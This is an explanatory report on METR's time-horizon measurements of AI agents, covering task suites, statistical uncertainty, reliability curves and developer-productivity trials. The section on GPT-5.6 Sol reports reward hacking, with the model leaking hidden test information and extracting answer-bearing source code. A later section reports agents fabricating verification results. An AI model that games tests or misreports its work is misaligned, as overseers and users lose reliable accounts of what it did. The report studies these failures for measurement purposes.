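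The January figures also predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from following a small number of results too closely. The estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally, because the suite was nearly saturated and the plausible range ran from about 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with TH1.1.

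The new tasks changed the slope as well as the horizons. METR reports these doubling times:

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The TH1 figure of 196 days differs from the 207 in the original paper because METR had since added models from later in 2025. The matching figure for TH1.1 is only partly independent confirmation, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their TH1 horizons for the early part of the line.

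The two suites give different trends for the later periods because TH1.1 produced shorter horizons for older models and longer ones for newer models, which makes the trend line steeper. The estimates fell by 35% and 57% for the two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it added them without a strict selection rule.

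Doubling every 131 days means about 7-fold growth a year and doubling every 89 days about 17-fold, compared with 3.6-fold for 196 days. The 2024 figure is the weakest of the three because it is fitted to fewer models over less time, so each model affects it more. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 came from crossing Fithian's flat stretch, where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a great deal. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes lies near the beginning of that stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of an hour lies beyond the end.

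### TH2

METR published results from its third suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents these results with other evidence on whether public models could speed up AI research and development. According to Newsroom America, the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites, and some are more open-ended. METR also included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and its staff marked these tasks themselves.

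The longer tasks restore some room to measure longer horizons. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, or a little under 40 hours a week. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A working week is close to that upper figure, although Cotra's forecast was for the older tasks.

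According to the same report, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. That is faster than the 131 days estimated under TH1.1 for models since 2023, but slower than the 89 days for models since 2024. These differences don't show that progress sped up or slowed down, because the change of suite alone moved the post-2023 figure by 34 days in January. The doubling time in METR's original paper was seven months. Press accounts of TH2 give it as four, which is closer to METR's later estimate for models since 2023.

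TH2 also relies much more on estimated difficulty. Paying several professionals to spend a week or more on each task is expensive, and many of them might not finish. Even in TH1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. If the estimators were wrong by the same factor on every task, the horizons would be wrong by that factor, but the doubling time would be unaffected. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time too. For example, if the estimators judged one-day tasks correctly but thought three-day tasks would take six days, a model with a three-day horizon would appear to have a six-day one, and METR would count an extra doubling that had not happened.

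## How uncertain the time-horizon estimates are

METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR computes such intervals by resampling. It draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family and attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each new data set. The spread of the resulting horizons shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. In a March 2026 research note, METR (2026) says the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty and often changes the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

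The interval doesn't account for any other errors, including errors in how long each task takes a person, errors in the assumed shape of the curve, and successes the model got by cheating. Some of these errors change every horizon by a similar factor, so they don't change the doubling time. Others mainly affect the newest models, so they also change the trend.

### Errors in the human times

People typically made about four timed attempts at each task in TH1.1. According to Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it had no valid timings or too few successes. Most of the long tasks are in this group, since METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. These estimates can be visibly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version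 of the contributor's own task and 10 hours for the hard one.

METR measured the size of these errors in a March note. When several people finished the same task, about 80% of their times were within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. For tasks with both an estimate and real timings, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the length suggested by the timings. A task that an expert estimated at 8 hours might therefore take anywhere from 2 to 32 hours.

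Random errors like these can inflate the time horizons of strong models instead of cancelling out. The tasks listed as the longest include a disproportionate number whose times are too high, just as the top scorers in an exam include some who were lucky. A strong model that solves these tasks appears to have handled longer work than it did. When METR capped every human time at 8 hours, the horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%.

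METR also tried a method called SIMEX, which adds noise to the human times, records how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to noise-free data. The method shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on the exact figure. When it added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%.

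The noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it makes the trend look somewhat steeper than it is. The distortion is small compared with the total rise in horizons. A 36% cut lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by about two thirds of a doubling, and that horizon was about seven and a half doublings above the first GPT-4's 4 minutes.

The human times may also be too long across the whole suite, because the people METR timed were new to the tasks. If the 5- to 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers on METR's own code held for the suite, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work by someone who knew the code. The true ratio is probably much smaller, since METR's tasks are self-contained and leave an expert less background to learn. On its results page, METR says only that its figures are likely overestimates. This error changes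 the trend only if the share of time saved by familiarity differs between long and short tasks.

### Failed attempts and the choice of people to time

METR averages the times of successful human attempts at a task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post from 29 November, reworks the analysis to allow for failed attempts, times based on only a few people, and tasks that nobody finished.

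The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. ErnestScribbler also tested the case where all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another. This changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

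METR's average human time leaves out people who gave up, and counting their failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The task contributor's notes describe two imaginary tasks, one that takes people between 1 and 10 hours and one that takes them between 1 and 100. Because the average excludes people who give up, the two tasks would have about the same measured time, if both got one. The correction for noise in the human times is similar in size but lowers horizons.

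ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data. If it did, the human times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and the horizon has grown faster than it appears. For example, suppose the true horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every 4 months. If the people timed on the long tasks work twice as fast as those timed on the short ones, the measured horizon rises only to 8 hours, and the doubling time appears to be 5.3 months. METR's contractors on software tasks had more experience than those on machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, which gives some reason to suspect this kind of bias.

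METR uses a 50% success rate at every task length, although people also fail many of the long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead compares models with the success rates people achieved, and finds a much shorter doubling time than the 6.8 months it gives for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. METR gives human success rates little weight because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. If people gave up for that reason, their failures are poor evidence of how hard the tasks were. The same objection applies to ErnestScribbler's increase of 28% to 47%.

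### The shape of the curve

Because METR's formula describes each model with just two numbers, failing easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. Strong models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A steep curve makes such failures almost impossible, so the best fit is a shallower one, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

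In January, METR (2026) described a related problem at the other end of the curve. If a model improves on tasks it rarely completes, its 80% horizon can fall, because the curve's two parameters are fitted to the easy and hard tasks together.

In a March note, METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, the reasonable ones shorten the 50% horizon by up to 35%, which usually leaves it inside METR's interval. The method that best predicted results on held-out tasks uses the same slope for every model. The choice of method affected Opus 4.6's estimate most because its horizon was closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths. Correcting METR's regularisation mistake also shortened recent models' horizons, by up to 20%, and changed those of earlier models less, which made the trend slightly less steep.

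Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) keep the common slope but drop the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They use item-response theory to give each AI an ability α and each task a difficulty θ. The chance p that the AI succeeds is then given by

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ,

where β is the same for every AI. A task's difficulty is the value of a function f at log₂(t), where t is the human time, plus an adjustment for the task's family and another for the task itself. METR's formula amounts to making f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead use a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which can level off but never fall.

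Nguyen and Fithian estimate an AI's horizon by finding the human time at which a typical task is just difficult enough to give the AI an even chance of success. Their fitted curve of difficulty against human time is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a slight increase in ability there makes the horizon much longer. An AI with a 15-minute horizon therefore has only slightly better chances than one with a 4-minute horizon, on tasks of any length. Equal multiples on METR's chart represent equal gains in ability only where the curve has the same slope.

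This correction matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, and some of those models' corrected horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian also tested the curves on task families left out of the fit, and theirs were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. They take the human times as given, so their correction doesn't address errors in those times.

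METR's chart is a good record of models' ability, even where its figures in minutes are misleading. After rescaling, the abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimated match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. They think this is because METR estimates each model's horizon from its results on tasks of every length, so one flat stretch has little influence. Ability has risen steadily with release date, and equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success on any given task by the same factor.

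### Too few long tasks

The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is easiest to estimate when the suite has many tasks that are easier for the model and many that are harder. For Opus 4.6, few tasks were hard enough. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that METR expected to take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. No task in TH1.1 was longer than 30 hours. The data could show that the horizon was more than a few hours but could hardly rule out a very long one. This is why the top of the interval is 5.5 times the estimate, while the bottom is less than half the estimate.

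Adding long tasks reduces this uncertainty. When METR roughly doubled the number of long tasks in TH1.1, the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

Running the same tasks more times helps much less. If attempts at a task were independent, METR's formula would predict that an AI either always succeeds or always fails on about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the actual figure was 83%. Most repeated attempts therefore added little information beyond the first.

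Because there are so few tasks, a handful can determine a model's estimated horizon. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this drop comes from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts at four of those tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

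METR found little sign that contamination explains the result. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks did not suggest that the model had memorised them. The tasks involve optimisation, and Opus 4.6 is also good at other tasks of that kind. The estimate still depends heavily on a few tasks. When METR leaves out the public tasks and removes the noise in human times, its estimate for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of the original interval.

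With so few tasks, a company could also influence its model's score. *how to game the metr plot* counts 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range where the best models of 2025 had their horizons. METR had published each task's topic. A developer who trained a model on similar problems, even for ordinary commercial reasons, could lengthen its horizon without improving its general ability as much. A commenter on the post replied that the evidence for exponential growth also includes the preceding six years and similar trends in other data sets. This is a fair defence of the trend, but a weaker defence of any single model's estimated horizon.

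METR publishes a horizon only when it can stand behind the estimate, and it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its chart eventually had gaps. The TH1.1 chart had no models later than Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. METR's results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon.

The small number of tasks also makes the trend uncertain. For models released since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time under TH1.1 runs from 107 to 161 days, which means the horizon grows between about 11-fold and 5-fold a year. The shape of the growth curve is uncertain too. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fits four different growth curves to the TH1.1 data. They fit about equally well and give similar values for the past, but their forecasts differ widely.

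### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

Reward hacking can make a success meaningless. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model does better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids, and it normally marks such runs as failures. In June 2026, it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

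In some runs, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's results for TH1.1 depend almost entirely on how it treats runs like these:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
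| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The top of the second interval is almost six years of full-time work, so the data effectively place no upper limit on the estimate.

None of the three rules gives a fair measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The remaining tasks may also be unusual, since the model had less opportunity to cheat on them or less to gain from it. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

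The choice of rule also changes the apparent trend. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, so over the four months to June, a horizon of 11.3 hours would mean no progress and one of 270 hours would mean four and a half doublings. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is reasonable, but because it relies partly on the trend, the model cannot also count as evidence for the trend.

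OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats. Any cheating that reviewers miss makes the estimated horizon too long. Counting every detected case as a failure makes it too short if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. If newer models cheat more, both errors will grow over time and distort the estimated doubling time, though they may partly offset each other.

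### The choice of tasks and scaffold

Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 changed some horizons by more than half, although the two suites share most of their tasks. Estimates from entirely different suites could differ by more. The new doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 lies inside TH1's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this is a weak test. The interval describes how much the result might vary with a completely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same.

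The scaffold usually matters less. METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks in its old software, Vivaria, and in the new software, Inspect:

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

The largest changes are about a third, in opposite directions. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which suggests that they are somewhat sensitive to the scaffold or its prompts. On the newer tasks, the three models METR tested in both set-ups had almost the same horizons in each. Because the differences have no consistent direction, they add noise to individual horizons but should have little effect on the doubling time. However, the comparison covers only METR's own set-ups. METR chooses between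 several scaffolds for each new model, including the companies' own products Claude Code and Codex, so a poor choice could still make one model look weaker than it is.

Task suites from other kinds of work give very different time horizons. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. One model might therefore have a horizon of minutes for one kind of work and days for another. Horizons from METR's main suite mostly describe performance in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

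For some kinds of work, a time horizon is hardly meaningful because the time a task takes humans poorly predicts whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite two cases where this was found, METR's work on video-understanding tasks and a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of labour-market tasks. A program can still fit a curve to such data and report where it crosses 50%, but a model with a longer horizon would not reliably do better on longer tasks.

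### What TH2 repaired

TH2 most directly addresses the shortage of long tasks, so METR can report a horizon of about a working week, well above the reliable range of TH1.1. On the open-ended tasks that METR's staff mark, a model cannot raise its score by finding hidden tests, but it might still find ways to impress the markers.

Human times are even less certain for the longer tasks in TH2, which relies mostly on estimates, according to press reports. In TH1.1, METR could at least check its estimates against real timings on other tasks, and about one in five was wrong by more than a factor of four. Nobody knows whether experts are better or worse at estimating a week's work than a day's. The title of the TH2 report by Kinniment and colleagues describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

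The relationship between human time and difficulty is also unknown for tasks this long. Nguyen and Fithian had no data beyond 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate there. It may hardly rise between one day and one week, perhaps because a week-long project is often several one-day tasks in a row. If so, a small improvement could raise a model's horizon from one day to one week, just as a small improvement once raised horizons from a few minutes to half an hour. If difficulty instead rises steeply after a few days, the horizon could stall while models keep improving at the same pace. METR's straight-line formula would not show either change.

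## How success falls as tasks get longer

A model with a 50% time horizon of a working week fails about half the week-long tasks it attempts. METR chose the 50% level because it is the easiest to estimate. Someone deciding whether to give the model a job needs to know the task length at which failures become too frequent, which may be a small fraction of the published horizon.

### When half is enough

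A 50% success rate can be enough if failures are easy to recognise and attempts are cheap to repeat. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a success takes 1/p attempts on average. Suppose a run costs $20 and an engineer needs 15 minutes to check the result. At a 50% success rate, each success requires an average of $40 in runs and half an hour of checking, which is worthwhile if the engineer would have needed a five-day working week to do the task. If checking each result takes three days, the engineer spends an average of six days checking, which is longer than doing the task directly.

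Retrying also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. A second attempt won't bring back a payment that went to the wrong account. The limits on failure are far stricter where people could die. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

### One chance of failure per step

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent fails each step with probability e, the failures are independent, and a single failed step ruins the task. Then

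success = (1 − e)^n.

To find the longest task the agent completes with probability q, set this equal to q and take logarithms:

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − e) ≈ −ln(q) / e.

If an agent fails each step independently with probability e, the number of steps it can complete with probability q, called its horizon, is about −ln(q)/e. This approximation works because ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small. At the 50% level, −ln(q) is 0.693, so an agent that fails 1% of steps has a horizon of about 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% doubles the horizon to about 138 steps.

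| Error rate per step | Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 78% | 277 steps |
| 0.125% | 99.875% | 88% | 554 steps |

This agent's horizon doubles with each of three successive improvements, while its success rate per step rises by less than one percentage point in total. Its score on a benchmark of 100-step tasks rises by 24 points, then 17, then 10, which makes its progress seem to be slowing.

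In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) distinguish bounded measures, such as a success rate that cannot exceed 100%, from unbounded ones, such as the horizon. They imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code after every few hours of work and wants it to be right more often. Once the agent is nearly always right over that interval, better models make little difference to this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can complete at a tolerable error rate, and benefits from every new model. Progress could therefore be slowing for the first engineer but not for the second.

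Fogelson and colleagues also calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times more training compute, based on a standard estimate of how compute reduces errors in predicting text. At that rate, doubling the horizon every 131 days would take almost 300,000 times more compute each year. Compute has grown far more slowly, so most of the growth in horizons must have other causes, such as better training methods or longer reasoning.

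Error correction may be another cause. The formula assumes that any error makes the task fail, but an agent that makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs half of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.5%. Its horizon is as long as that of an agent that makes half as many errors and repairs none.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's data, with human time in place of steps. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute of human time if nothing has gone wrong so far. If it is constant, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive material:

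success = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the task's human time and h is the 50% horizon. An agent with an even chance of completing a day's work has a one-in-four chance of completing two days' work.

The same formula gives the horizon at success rate q as h × ln(q) / ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. With a doubling time of seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

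Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two. METR's original estimates for four models, including those for Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, allow a simple test:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if hazard is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
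| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 93 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | about 1 hour | 0.07 | 4.7 hours |

The 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but almost five times too long for Opus 4.6. METR's regularisation mistake explains part of the gap, because it lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), generally shortened 80% horizons. But even with Opus 4.6's corrected 50% horizon of about 12 hours, a constant hazard would predict an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours.

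### Falling risk or different tasks

One possible explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve,

success = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is less than 1. Hamilton estimated a k of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), to abandon the constant-hazard hypothesis.

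Differences between tasks could produce the same curve as a falling hazard, even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is then 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon only 44 minutes, less than half of what Ord's rule predicts. On five-hour tasks, it fails almost all the hard ones and completes almost all the easy ones, so its success rate falls slowly beyond that length and is still 44% at 20 hours.

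Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. Such a curve could even come from tasks whose hazards rise. The last three models in the table meet this condition.

Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. For several frontier models the results suggested a rising hazard, but on TH1.1 this was no longer significant when Zhao used only tasks with real human timings. The finding of a rising hazard also depends on the assumption that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task.

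Zhao tested that assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. Most of this drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger drop.

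The error rate per step can therefore rise with the length of the task, which the simple formula does not allow for. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate fell back to about the level for short chains. Dividing a job into parts and checking each one may help for the same reason. However, results from two small models doing arithmetic are only weak evidence about frontier agents writing software.

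### Why the 95% horizon is unknown

METR's formula gives a task length, or horizon, for any success rate. The original estimates for Opus 4.6 are an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) on a one-hour task and a 50% chance (even odds) on a 14.5-hour task. The log-odds therefore fall by 1.386 over 3.86 doublings of task length, or 0.36 per doubling. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.94. Reaching that rate requires halving the 14.5-hour task length 8.2 times, which gives a 95% horizon of about 3 minutes.

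This figure depends mainly on the shape of the curve. A constant hazard with the same 50% horizon would give a 95% horizon of 64 minutes, while a Weibull curve through the same 50% and 80% points would give 2 minutes. The 99% horizon would be 13 minutes with the constant hazard, 7 seconds with METR's curve and 2 seconds with the Weibull. In Ord's comparison of curves fitted to METR's data, the Weibull gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's formula did.

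There isn't enough data to tell which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's curve fitted seven others better. The two curves are almost the same between 20% and 80% success. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 tasks, but TH1.1 had only 228 of all lengths. The choice of curve matters much less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared an exponential with a logistic curve on another set of problems, and the two ranked models in nearly the same order.

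A 3-minute horizon also falls in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small change in Opus 4.6's success rate on such tasks could move its 95% horizon from one end of that range to the other. A few faulty tasks could have an even larger effect. If broken instructions or scoring made 5% of short tasks impossible, a perfect agent would only just reach 95%.

The 80% horizon is also uncertain, partly because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. It could mean the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a typical task, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen one. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that the random-task horizon is about a tenth as long, because hard tasks lower the average success rate. The random-task horizon is more relevant to a user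 who cannot tell in advance which tasks will be hard.

Some models' success rates don't fall smoothly as tasks get longer. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* pointed out that the model solved a quarter of the 2-to-4-hour tasks but about half of the 4-to-16-hour tasks. Something other than length made the shorter group harder for that model. A curve fitted to both groups is shallow, which results in a short 80% horizon.

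### Failures that repeat

An agent may fail a task because it made an unlucky choice in one run, or because it cannot do the task at all. Comparing its average success rate with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, helps distinguish these causes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives an example from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents use tools to help simulated users. GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt and 25% of the time on all eight attempts at the same task. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts only 2% of the time.

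The difference arises because success rates vary between tasks, and the agent almost always completes some of them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes detecting this variation from the gap between pass^k and the kth power of the average success rate.

METR's data show the same pattern. Zhao cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's calculation of the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs. Averaged over models, this length is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the chance of success depended only on a task's length, it would be nearly eight times shorter, based on GPT-5's fitted curve. Most failures therefore come from the task and would recur in another run.

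Retrying has limited value because GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. Retries could therefore raise its success rate there only to about two thirds, even if each attempt were cheap. Repeated failures can, however, help users learn which kinds of task not to give the agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes consistency, which is getting the same outcome by a similar route each time, from predictability, which includes whether the system is right when it is confident.

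There is only indirect evidence on whether consistency has improved as fast as average accuracy. For models up to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time for the 80% horizon as for the 50% horizon. Over the following year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 15-fold while the 80% horizon grew only fourfold. This suggests that consistency has lagged, although METR changed its tasks in between and the regularisation mistake exaggerated the difference.

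Hamilton's fits show no such lag, because k hardly changed as models improved. Horizons at every success rate should therefore have grown by similar factors. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a much lower k than earlier models because its 80% horizon was so short, and was puzzled when it did not. Neither comparison measures consistency directly, because an 80% horizon can be short even if the agent gives the same result on every attempt at each task. A direct test would compare pass^k across generations of models on the same tasks.

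### Where errors enter a long run

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the first error that led to the failure. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. The most common errors were bad decisions made with adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as reporting a check that the agent had never done. *Failure as a Process* (2026) also found, in 1,794 runs by coding agents, that the first error usually came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

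Early errors don't show that the hazard falls during a task, because if an agent makes several errors in a run, the first will tend to come early even when the hazard is constant. Neither study establishes how often agents make similar errors early in a run and then recover.

In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the agents had seen or written something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of those runs, no agent mentioned this evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong, but the agents' responses never fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the error.

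Restoring the agent to an earlier point in the run would often have failed too. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it. Restoring the earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. A separate judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 70 runs, but nobody reran the agents with such a judge to test whether they would succeed.

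A Claude model traced the errors. In 59% of the 88 runs where the two could be compared, the first error it picked was within one step of the mistake that human annotators identified as decisive. Most of the runs involved searching for information to answer questions, so the percentages may not apply to a week of software work.

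## What agents do on real work

When an agent presents a broken result as finished, its user has to spend time finding the fault. Benchmark scores don't include this time or the time people spend writing instructions and waiting. A controlled trial can account for all of it by measuring how long people take to finish real tasks with and without AI.

### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

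METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it. Before the trial, they had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by about 20%.

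The slowdown finding is now out of date. Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and METR estimates that 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of only about an hour. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, while agents performed more like newcomers in METR's tests on its own code. The result never applied to programmers in general, because an agent that works like a capable newcomer has little to offer someone who has maintained the same code for five years.

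The finding about self-assessment has held up better. These developers were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, even though they knew the work well and had just finished it. Surveys in which programmers say AI saves them time are therefore weak evidence that it does.

### Why the follow-up underestimated the gain

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, and published an update on 24 February 2026. For developers who had also taken part in the first trial, it estimated that AI made tasks 18% shorter, with a 95% interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For new recruits, it estimated that tasks were 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals include zero, so the raw data alone don't establish that AI saved any time.

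METR nevertheless concluded that recent models speed developers up materially. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part, or withheld particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Anyone who submitted a task risked having to do it without AI. The study was therefore most likely to miss the tasks on which AI helped most.

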